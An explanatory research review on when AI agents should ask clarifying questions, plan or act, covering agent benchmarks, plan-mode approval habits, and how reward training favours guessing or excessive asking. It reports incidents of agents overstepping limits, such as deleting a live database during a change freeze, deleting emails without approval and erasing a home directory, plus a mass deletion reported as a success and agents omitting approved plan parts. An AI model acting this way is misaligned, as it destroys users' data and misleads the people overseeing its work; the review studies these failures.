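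*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) separates two meanings of "irreversible". In the first, the agent's tools can't undo an action, such as deleting a record or sending a message. In the second, the tools can undo the action, such as changing a setting, but it needed permission that nobody gave, and undoing it doesn't supply that permission.

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. A long task contains many actions, however. If each of 100 actions independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, more than half of such tasks would include at least one:

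$$1 - 0.992^{100} \approx 0.55$$

Actions that an agent can't reverse probably occur mostly in certain jobs, such as answering customers' emails. Either way, the agent can do most of its work without asking and stop before those few steps.

### Coding agents with missing details

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou et al., 2025) used GPT-4o to replace 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects with vague summaries. Coding agents got the full report, the summary alone, or the summary and a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions about it.

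All six models did worst with the summary alone, better when they asked questions, and best with the full report. Asking questions increased the number of problems solved by up to 74%. By asking questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 reached only 54%.

In that test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues told the agents that the user had details they couldn't see and that they must ask for them. The researchers then mixed summaries with full reports and allowed questions without requiring them. Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the summaries and asked unnecessary ones on 8% of the full reports. When the instructions stressed that success depended on asking, those figures fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under either set of instructions. The summaries were vaguer than most real reports, so the gaps should have been easy to notice.

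*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 100 tasks based on freelance jobs for which clients had paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client, then built the software alone, and passed only if the software met every test. GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 60%.

| Model | No questions | Questions before coding | Questions before and during coding | Full requirements from the start |
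|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 26% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 13% | 71% |

Agents that guessed without asking almost always failed, though the tests were strict about details such as the program's output format, where a real client might have accepted a reasonable guess. Asking wasn't enough either. When the agents stopped asking, the client had fully explained only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. The agents couldn't show the client a partial version, so the experiment doesn't compare asking questions with showing prototypes.

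Some gaps in a request appear only after work has begun. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks with about four such gaps each. One request is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Agents can ask a simulated person, who answers only questions about a real gap.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, agent must ask |
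|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |

These pass rates make the agents' judgement look worse than it was, because one unresolved gap was enough to fail a task. An agent that independently resolved each gap 80% of the time would clear all four only 41% of the time. Trinh and colleagues therefore also scored the questions themselves. Precision (P) is the share of questions that concerned a real gap, and recall (R) is the share of gaps that the agent asked about:

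$$\text{score} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

An agent that asks 50 questions, of which only 8% are relevant, and covers 80% of the gaps scores 14.5%. Opus 4.6 scored highest on the database tasks, at 57.5%, but only 29.9% on the software tasks.

### Look, then ask, then build

The last two experiments seem to support opposite approaches. Li and colleagues got better results when all the questions came before the coding, while Trinh and colleagues' agents had to start work to find out what was missing. On database tasks, Opus 4.6 found 11% of the gaps when it could read only the request and 61% when it could also explore the database.

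Both results make sense if the agent reads the available files before it asks. The agents in *SWE-Clar* could inspect the client's files during the questioning, but could not write the program. In *Ambig-SWE*, Sonnet 4 read the code first and asked roughly four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six, including some it could have answered by reading the code, and learned only slightly more than Sonnet 4.

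In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly an answer becomes less useful as the agent works. They removed information from 84 tasks and supplied it at a fixed point in the agent's work, whether or not the agent had asked for it. The table shows the proportion of short tasks that an agent completed in at least one of three attempts.

| When the information arrived | Missing goal | Missing data source |
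|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

The tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so "10% of the way through" means after one or two actions. The agent needed to know the goal before doing almost anything, but could learn about a data source a little later. Some of these groups were very small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

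Gulati and colleagues explain the decline with a simple limit:

$$\text{value of a late answer} \le \text{value at the start} \times (1 - C)$$

C is the share of the agent's actions so far that depend on the missing information. If 60% of them do, the answer keeps at most 40% of its original value. This assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. A coding agent can often delete its work and start again, so the main loss from a late answer is time.

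Agents asked too late when they chose for themselves when to ask. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Anthropic reports that, in real use, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval.

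People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), so Claude Code evidently didn't learn everything it needed by asking questions. New users interrupted about 5% of its turns and experienced users about 9%. New users let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. Claude itself sorted the reasons for interrupting into categories. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

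More recent models still ask questions poorly in some settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for simulated users. On requests for information, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, and every other model in 5% or fewer. Across all tasks and models, 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

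### Vague instructions and dangerous commands

Under the cost model, an agent should ask more often when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 69 maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, each worded in 32 ways. The agents, mostly running on small or older models, could act without anyone's approval.

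The agents acted 65.5% of the time when the wording implied that a mistake would be contained, and 64.0% of the time when it implied that a mistake would affect a shared or live system. They responded more to whether the request identified its target, but not nearly enough. They acted on 71% of requests that named the exact target, and did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of those cases. When the request used a phrase like "the old one" that fitted several things, they still acted 60% of the time but were right in only 9% of those cases.

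Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives an agent an obvious question to ask, while danger doesn't point to any missing fact. The software around the model also affected how often it asked. The same OpenAI model asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's own coding tool and 11% in another, perhaps because only the first explicitly gave it the option.

Such mistakes have happened outside tests. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) lists a Replit agent that deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, and an OpenClaw agent that deleted a Meta safety director's emails. The director had told the agent to wait for approval, and said it deleted the emails because it lost that instruction when it summarised its conversation history. An instruction to ask first is useful, but a limit that the surrounding software enforces doesn't depend on the model remembering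 it.

### Plans, multiple-choice questions and branches

Many coding agents have a plan mode, in which they can read files but not change the project. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how it works. The agent explores the project and writes a plan listing which files it would change and how. The developer can question or revise the plan, and the agent starts building only after the developer approves it.

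A plan is a kind of draft, and it takes much less work to produce than a full one. A user who spends five minutes reading the plan may prevent an hour of work in the wrong direction. The plan shows the agent's approach but not how the finished program will feel to use, so the user may still need a prototype of the screen.

Products also let agents ask multiple-choice questions. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude sends its questions and options to the application, which displays them and returns the user's selections. Claude often asks these questions in plan mode, before it proposes anything. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a similar tool that pauses the agent's research. LangChain's *ASK USER TOOL DESCRIPTION* tells agents to use such a tool when, for example, several approaches are valid or only the user has the information.

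An agent that writes research reports can likewise ask before it starts searching. Many requests in Wen's logs left out limits such as which years to cover or whether to look at adults or children. A user can supply these in seconds, which could save a long search.

Programmers can also have an agent work on a separate branch, a parallel version of a project's files. The main version doesn't change until the programmer merges the branch, and deleting the branch discards the agent's changes as easily as a draft speech. But deleting it doesn't undo an email the agent sent or a change it made to a live database while testing its work.

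Ronacher (2025), a programmer who gives Claude Code full permissions, avoided its built-in plan mode because the mode originally kept asking for approval. Ronacher instead has the agent ask clarifying questions and works with it on a written hand-off file.

### Approving without reading

A plan protects the user only if they read it. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or passed them through. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could reverse the work or expected to check the result. One said repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

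Felder and colleagues cite an earlier system in which engineers approved 82% of plans, and Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. Rates this high could mean that people approve carelessly, or that most of the plans and actions were fine. A survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), is more worrying. Most wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous (57%) and before critical changes (65%), but 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not significantly less likely to do this.

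Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, a tool that highlights a plan's assumptions and main decisions and lets developers comment on each. Sixteen developers used it for one task and an ordinary plan mode for another. With Waypoint, they spent 18 minutes on review and revision, compared with 8 in plan mode, and made more requests about what the software should do (15 vs. 7) and how to test it (20 vs. 6).

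They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but didn't do significantly better on a quiz about the plan and the project. The quiz had only three questions, so it could have missed a real improvement. Still, a clearer plan may increase people's confidence more than their understanding.

Agents don't always follow an approved plan, either. They carried out 31 of the 33 checkable requests that developers had added to Waypoint plans, and 11 of the 18 added to plans made with the ordinary plan mode. One program built from an ordinary plan passed every test of the required features even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile parts.

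### Cleaning up a folder

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Clean up my Downloads folder." The folder holds 1,200 files, including holiday photos, old installers, duplicate invoices and a few documents that exist nowhere else. "Clean up" could mean sorting the files or deleting some of them, and the user may not have decided which ones to keep.

| Approach | What the agent does | If it has misunderstood |
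|---|---|---|
| Question | Asks whether to sort or delete | The user corrects it before it does anything |
| Plan | Looks through the folder and proposes changes | The user can correct it, if they read the plan |
| Reversible action | Moves unwanted files to a holding folder | The user can restore them, if they notice |
| Direct deletion | Deletes the files it considers unwanted | The user may lose the only copy |

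An assistant sorting a folder can reasonably ask "Should I delete anything, or just sort?" because the user can answer at once. Asking "Which files do you still need?" would make the user go through the folder, which is the job they wanted to hand over.

A plan can settle the rest, provided it is short. Nobody will check a list of 1,200 file names. The agent could write:

> I'd sort 640 photos by year and move 310 old installers and 90 exact duplicates to a holding folder. I'd leave the other 160 files where they are and delete nothing. Four of the installers are for programs I can't find online any more: [names]. Should I leave those too?

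This directs the user's attention to four files, where their answer could matter.

If the folder is private, the agent could reasonably skip the plan, move the files and keep a record of where each one came from. The user might not realize they need a file until they look for it a month later, so the agent should ask before emptying the holding folder. In a shared folder, even moving files can do harm that moving them back won't undo, such as when a colleague can't find a contract just before a meeting.

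The agent also has to tell the user what it has done, because a user who doesn't know that a file has moved can't ask for it back. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that might have matched more than one item. Some agents acted more often when they could undo the action, but most agents rarely told the user about the other match.

An assistant can reasonably delete files without asking when the request is precise, such as "Delete the .tmp files in Downloads." When the request is only to "clean up", deleting without asking saves a few seconds but risks a permanent loss, because agents often work through typed commands, which usually bypass the recycle bin. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3 Flash carried out a mass deletion without asking for confirmation and reported it as a success.

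Moving files also protects against mistakes that asking about the user's wishes would not catch. In another incident from the insurance paper, an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol erased a user's home directory because it had filled in the wrong location. This could have happened even if the user had explained exactly what to delete.

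## How do reward signals favour answering or asking?

Assistants often guess when they could ask, partly because of how engineers reward them. Raters usually compare single replies, so they can read a finished draft but not the better draft that a question would have led to. Some other rewards can make an assistant ask too much.

### From two replies to a score

Suppose a rater sees the request for a birthday speech with two possible replies. One is a 400-word speech, and the other is "Is there a story about him that only your family knows?" The rater picks the speech, and engineers use the choice to train a reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, give the usual formula for this training:

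$$\text{loss} = -\ln\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}\right)$$

The fraction is the Bradley–Terry probability that people prefer the chosen reply. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen reply leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two. Training reduces the loss by raising the score of the speech and lowering the score of the question.

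When engineers then train the assistant on these scores, they add a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from the starting model (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

The rater can only imagine how the user would answer the question and what the assistant would then write. The daughter might have replied with the story of her father's all-night drive, and the assistant might then have written a much better speech.

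*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how raters read, includes a pair of replies to someone who wanted interesting flavourings for beef patties. The first tentatively suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, phrased as a question. The second mentioned mayonnaise and mustard, and added that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. This is only one pair, but the rater chose the second reply even though the first had better suggestions.

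### Instructions to raters

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes more than 40,000 comparisons and the guide that its raters followed. Raters score each reply's overall helpfulness, which has the most influence on which reply wins. They also score its correctness and completeness from 1 to 5. A reply gets 5 if it completes the task, and 1 if the task is "not at all attempted for no good reason". A reply that only asks a question can easily look as if it hasn't attempted the task.

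The guide does tell raters that the conversation may continue, that the best reply is sometimes a clarifying question, and that they should generally prefer a reply that addresses an ambiguity. But they may mark a reply down for ignoring an ambiguity only if this makes it confusing or misleading, and not if it follows a natural reading of the request. A speech for the daughter to give follows a natural reading, so raters may not mark it down for ignoring the ambiguity, even if her father will be the speaker.

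Raters also skip all requests for medical, legal or financial advice, where a wrong guess could do the most harm. The comparisons therefore leave out many of the cases where asking matters most.

### A vote of 70 to 30

In an invented example, an assistant gets an ambiguous request and guesses the meaning that 70% of users have in mind. An immediate answer is worth 10 points to those users and −10 to the other 30%. Asking first is worth 9 points to everyone, because the answer is then right but the user has had to answer a question.

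| | Answer immediately | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the 70% | 10 | 9 |
| Value to the 30% | −10 | 9 |
| Average value | 4 | 9 |
| Share of votes | 70% | 30% |

Asking is worth more than twice as much on average, but the immediate answer wins the vote. In a Bradley–Terry model, that vote gives the answer a lead of

$$\ln\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right) \approx 0.85$$

Votes show how many people prefer a reply, but not how much is at stake for each of them. Suppose a draft is worth 10 points if it guesses correctly what the user wants and −10 if it doesn't, while asking is worth 9. Users whose wants were guessed correctly would lose one point by being asked, while the others would gain 19. If the guess is right with probability p, asking wins the vote only when p is below 50%. But asking has the higher average value whenever 20p − 10 is less than 9, or p is below 95%.

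Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general version of this result. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as what each user meant. With hidden context, the usual training ranks replies by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. With two replies, this is a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that training on numerical scores instead of choices recovers the average value. In the illustration, the question would then win by 9 to 4.

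Reinforcement learning can turn a modest majority preference for answering into an assistant that almost always answers. In theory, optimal training under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model multiplies the odds of one reply over another by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference in their rewards and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds in favour of answering by about 4,800. An assistant that initially asked half the time would end up asking about once in 4,800 requests. Real training normally stops before reaching this limit, but there is no reason to expect the assistant to settle at asking 30% of the time.

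Engineers can recover some of the lost information by recording how strongly raters prefer a reply. One version of the formula in *HelpSteer2-Preference* counts "slightly better" once, "better" twice and "much better" three times. In the illustration, 70 ratings of "slightly better" for the answer would count as 70, and 30 ratings of "much better" for the question would count as 90, so the formula would favour the question.

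However, the same researchers' data cleaning could reverse this. They keep the three most similar judgements of each pair and drop the pair if even those differ too much. If five people from the illustration judged every pair, a majority would prefer the answer in 84% of pairs and the question in 16%. Cleaning would leave only the majority's judgements. Weighted by strength, these would count as 84 for the answer and 49 for the question, so the answer would win again. Cleaning removes careless judgements, but it can also remove those of people whose meaning the assistant missed.

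The illustration overstates support for questions because everyone in it knows what they meant and how each reply would turn out. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, raters judge replies to requests that other people typed to chatbots. They probably tend to adopt the most natural reading of a request, so the vote against a question could be more lopsided than 70 to 30.

### How training changed what models ask

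*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) tested how often models check that they have understood. The researchers took 300 conversations in which one person gave emotional support, taught English or asked for a donation, and had GPT-3.5 write its own version of each of that person's turns. They then counted clarifying questions, follow-up questions, and acknowledgements such as "I see". GPT-3.5's turns were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain one of these.

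To see where the difference came from, they also trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, first on example replies and then on preferences between replies. They tested it on the emotional support conversations.

| Share of turns | People | Mistral after examples | Mistral after preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
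| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

Training on examples had no consistent effect on how well the model's choices matched people's. But the more the researchers trained it on preferences, the less it asked questions or acknowledged things at the points where people had, and they conclude that preference training erodes this behaviour.

There is decent evidence that preference training makes models worse at timing their checks, and weaker evidence that it makes them ask fewer clarifying questions. Follow-up questions became less common after training. Clarifying questions did not, but they were too rare to measure well. In other models trained on human preferences, the three behaviours became 7% or 12% less common on average, depending on the training method, while the match with people's timing fell by about 40%.

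*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found that in real conversations with OpenAI's models, the models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns and users did so in 6% of theirs. The paper presents this as people clarifying three times as often, but users and assistants have different roles. In conversations where a person played the assistant, they also clarified in only 2% of their turns.

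The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. In the one set of logs that identified users, 10.7% of sessions began with someone repeating or correcting a request from the previous half hour. Users had to correct or reword something 12% of the time on the first turn, and 30% of the time when they had just done so.

The researchers then built a test from these logs. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, behaved correctly in 96% of cases where no question was needed, but in only 2% of cases where one was. The test is harsh on drafting, though, because it requires a follow-up question whenever the user is likely to follow up. In the paper's example, a user reads a story and then asks, "Can you make it longer?" That user may have been happy to get the story first.

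### Do raters dislike questions?

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, examined seven widely used preference datasets. They used software to find how paired replies differed, then estimated how each difference affected a reply's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

| Dataset | What the reply does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 points |
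| HH-RLHF | Ends with a generic question, such as "Anything else?" | +8 points |
| PRISM | Asks a follow-up question | −5 points |
| Reddit | Gives brief, direct advice without asking for clarification | +31 points |
| Reddit | Asks no follow-up questions | −9 points |
| Tulu | Asks for clarification when information is missing or unclear | +4 points |

People mostly prefer direct advice to a question that replaces it, but they can like a reply more for including a question when the question follows an answer or when information is clearly missing. People comparing chatbots in LMArena showed no clear preference either way. These findings are correlations, and the Reddit figure also reflects a preference for brevity.

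The seven-point gap in HH-RLHF amounts to a vote of about 53.5 to 46.5, much closer than 70 to 30. But with β at 0.1, even that gap would cut the odds of asking to about a quarter of their starting value. Movva and colleagues warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn to avoid any uncertainty, when the raters only wanted a helpful answer where one was possible.

The preferences that Mistral learned from came from GPT-4, so human raters can't be the whole explanation. In that dataset, 13.8% of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of rejected ones. GPT-4 may have learned this preference from human ratings in its own training, but replacing human raters with a model won't necessarily solve the problem.

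Text that models learn from before preference training probably matters too. The 2025 study suggests that pretraining text contains so many articles about following instructions that models lean towards doing so from the start. Mistral asked few clarifying questions even before preference training, and only 11.8% of its example conversations contained a question from the assistant.

The format of the comparisons is the explanation with the clearest logic, but none of these studies isolates its effect. To do that, researchers would need the same raters to judge the same replies with and without the rest of the conversation. The evidence is too limited to settle this, but it is consistent with an account in which models learn from imitation to ask rarely, and comparisons of single replies do little to change that. Some researchers now train assistants on rewards based on later turns.

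### When a computer checks the answer

Engineers also train models on tasks that software can mark, such as maths problems with known answers and programs with tests. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. If no user is present, a model that asks a question gets no reply and earns 0. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so the reward favours guessing over asking, however unsure the model is.

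Most of these tasks include everything the model needs, so it rarely has a reason to ask. It is unclear how far the habit of not asking carries over to speeches and emails. In the 2025 test, o3-mini, a model trained to reason through problems, scored the same as GPT-4o.

*Reasoning While Asking* (2026) describes reasoning models as "passive solvers", trains them on problems with missing information, and gives them turns to ask for it. Answering directly usually fails on these problems, so the reward favours asking. The model also gets a bonus for efficient, helpful questions, but only if its final answer is correct. Automatic checks can therefore encourage questions, as long as something answers them during training.

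The size of a single penalty can affect both how accurately a model answers and how often it points out problems with a question. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), a model could decline to answer and explain what was wrong or missing. When it wasn't penalised for declining answerable questions, it did best on the unanswerable ones, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell sharply. Adding a penalty restored much of that accuracy but made the model less likely to point out real problems.

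### Rewards for too many questions

Heavy penalties for mistakes have a similar effect. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If a correct answer earns one point and asking earns none, an assistant that loses one point for a wrong answer should answer when it is more than 50% sure. Raising the penalty to nine points means it should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The higher threshold may be sensible for a medical dose, but it would be irritating if an assistant asked which Rochester the user meant when it was already 85% sure.

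Simulated users can also understate how much questions bother people. In the 70–30 illustration, asking was worth 9 instead of 10 because questions are a nuisance. A simulated user who answers instantly and never complains removes that penalty, so the assistant should ask unless it is certain. If real users' dislike of questions lowers the value of asking to 6, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 80% sure. An assistant trained only on the simulation would ask those users far too often.

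A company that rewards an assistant for longer conversations creates the same problem more directly, because even a pointless question may prompt the user to send another message.

Preference ratings can also encourage too many questions. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes an attempt to correct a reward model for clinical counselling by adding penalties, including one for asking two or more questions in a turn and another for wrapping a question in hypotheticals and metaphors. In counselling, though, asking questions is a large part of the task itself.

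Instructions have the same weakness. When the 2023 researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask more, its follow-up questions rose from 11% of turns to 42%, compared with 28% for people, but their timing improved only slightly. Ta and colleagues also found that prompts changed how models balanced efficiency against finding the right meaning.

### Are the raters simply right?

Raters may favour immediate answers because most users want them. In the illustration, 70% of users are better off without the question. The value of −10 for a wrong answer is also an assumption, and it might be 7 if the user can fix the answer with a short message. Answering immediately would then be worth 9.1 on average, slightly more than asking, and the majority vote would favour the better reply.

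That is plausible for many everyday requests. If the assistant guesses that the daughter is giving the speech when her father is, she will notice in the first line and say so.

But raters often don't know enough to judge replies to an unclear request. Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters know more in *Contextualized Evaluations*. For a query like "Is coffee good for you?", the researchers had language models invent relevant details, such as whether the user had high blood pressure, and then had people compare replies from pairs of models.

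| What people preferred | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had the details | 40% | 49% | 11% |
| Only the raters had them | 41% | 51% | 9% |
| The raters and the models had them | 53% | 33% | 14% |

When only the raters had the details, their verdict on this pair hardly changed, which supports the view that they were judging reasonably. When the models had the details too, the result reversed. A model could have learned those details by asking, so the model that guesses best may not be the one that would reply best after asking a question. Raters also based fewer of their judgements on things like style and length when they had the details. The comparison used only 100 queries, and it didn't test replies written with the details against replies written without them.

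In Zheng's experiment, half the participants experienced both the questions and what followed. They were slightly more satisfied than the others but accepted more mistakes, so their satisfaction isn't a perfect guide either. Even a rater who reads the whole conversation can miss a joke that will upset a guest on Saturday.

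## Can a model be taught to choose between drafting and asking?

Training can teach a model to ask better questions, but teaching it when to ask has been harder. Most methods let the model choose only between an answer and a question. They also rely on simulated users who know exactly what they want, so they can't teach a model that a draft can help users work out what they want.

### Scoring a question by the answer it leads to

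People who compare single replies can't see what a question leads to. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) therefore simulates the next turns of the conversation before deciding which reply is better.

Their method starts with a factual question and several simulated users, each expecting a different answer. It compares six clarifying questions with one direct answer. After each clarifying question, every simulated user gives a reply that fits the answer they expect, and the model then answers them. A reply's score is the share of users who end up with the right answer:

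$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{users who get the answer they expected}}{\text{all users}}$$

Suppose three users ask "Who played Annie?", one about each of the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Naming the 1982 actress is right for one user, so it scores 1/3. Asking "Which film?" scores 1 if the model can then answer correctly for all three films, but only 1/3 if it can do so just for the 1982 film. In that case the two replies tie, and the method selects the direct answer because asking takes up the users' time without getting any more of them the right answer.

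This solves the problem of the 70–30 vote. Users whose meaning the model guessed correctly get the right answer either way, so the comparison depends on the other users, who are better served by a question. But the method penalizes a question only in the tie-break. If a direct answer satisfies 95 users out of 100 and a question satisfies 96, the method prefers the question, even though all 100 then have to answer it so that one more is satisfied.

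Zhang and colleagues trained three open models on these comparisons and tested them on 1,960 questions. The scores, out of 100, combine the share of the expected answers that a model gave with the share of its answers that were expected.

| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on examples | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
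| Always asks, then trained on scores for single replies | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then trained on simulated later turns | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses, trained on simulated later turns | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Simulating later turns improved the questions by five to seven points over training on examples alone. An ordinary reward model added at most 2.4 points and made Llama 3 slightly worse.

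The models that could choose whether to ask a question did so 56% to 61% of the time, and they weren't very good at choosing when to ask. Llama 2's choices matched people's judgements of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for choosing at random. It was somewhat better at recognising when a direct answer would do (61.9% against 55.4%).

Always asking also raised Llama 3's score on *unambiguous* questions, which needed no clarification, from 31.2 to 42.9. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that asking questions helps a model find the right answer in general. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4, which simulated the user, could see the expected answer and hint at it. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer itself, but hints could still get through. Someone who asks who played Annie can say which film they mean but can't hint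 at an answer they don't know, so some of the improvement would probably disappear with real users.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, applied the same idea to writing documents, programming and maths. Their model can reply in any form, including a draft with a question. To score a reply, they simulate three continuations of up to two more turns each, with GPT-4o-mini as the user, and average the results of this formula:

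$$\text{reward} = \text{task success} - \min(\lambda \times \text{tokens},\,1) + \text{interactivity}$$

Task success measures how closely a document resembles a target article, whether a program passes its tests, or whether a maths answer is right. The token count covers everything the user reads and writes. λ is 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for the other tasks, so 1,000 tokens (about 750 words) lower the score by 0.1 or 0.5 points. Another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1.

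In one example, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes one that also converts everything to lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't request. The trained model first asks about the user's requirements, then writes a program that passes every test. A judge that saw only the first replies preferred the program with the unwanted changes. Both replies scored zero on a test of immediate correctness, because the original model's program was wrong and the trained model hadn't written one yet. The question scored clearly higher when the replies were evaluated using simulated continuations of the conversation.

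Wu and colleagues report that task performance rose by an average of 18.5% over the best baseline, which was the original model with instructions to ask questions. The absolute gains were small. Programs passed their tests 13% of the time instead of 11%, and maths answers were right 16.5% of the time instead of 12.5%.

Interactivity rose much more, from 0.62 to 0.92 for documents. By the published formula, the average results for documents improve by about 0.34 points, 0.30 of which comes from interactivity. Under the judging instructions, an assistant that "asks all relevant questions" gets top marks for interactivity, so a model can earn a higher reward by asking more even if the document barely improves.

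The trained model sometimes asks before doing anything, as in the word-splitting example, and sometimes combines questions with drafting. When helping with an article about optimism, it asked about the tone, wrote some of the content and suggested adding anecdotes. On a separate test with questions about short stories, a version trained only on programming asked for clarification more often than the original model, even when the question was clear. It asked on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16%, and on 28% of clear ones, up from 10%.

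Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with the trained model than with the original. People using the trained model finished 10.4% sooner than those using the original and 15.6% sooner than those using the one instructed to ask. One participant complained that the trained model asked for information they had already given.

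These are good results, but the study's design favored an assistant that asks questions. Before starting, participants had to answer at least six planning questions about their piece, so they had already worked out much of what they wanted. They also had to exchange at least eight messages with the assistant, even if they loved the first draft, and the instructions encouraged them to answer its questions.

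### Questions that matter and that users can answer

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are worth asking about a bug report. They had GPT-5 remove different kinds of information from 500 reports and ran a coding agent on 700 of the shortened versions. The agent solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

To estimate how much each kind of information mattered, they used Shapley values, which divide a joint result among the things that contributed to it. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time with neither the error message nor a description of the correct behaviour, 40% with only the message, 25% with only the description, and 50% with both. The message adds 20 points if it is provided first and 25 if it is provided after the description, so its Shapley value is the average, 22.5. The description adds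 5 points if it is provided first and 10 if it is provided second, so its value is 7.5. The two values add up to the full 30-point improvement.

In the real data, information about the error accounted for the largest share of total importance (34%), followed by details of how to write the fix (18%) and the software version (16%). A description of the correct behaviour accounted for only 10.5%. The margins of error overlapped, so the exact order is uncertain.

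Even an important question is useless if the user can't answer it. The researchers counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Most users can answer "Which Python version?" but not "What is the middleware execution order?", which is about the program's inner workings.

They then trained CLARITI, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes questions for a separate coding agent. Its reward is the average of four scores:

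$$\text{reward} = \frac{\text{new} + \text{varied} + \text{answerable} + \text{important}}{4}$$

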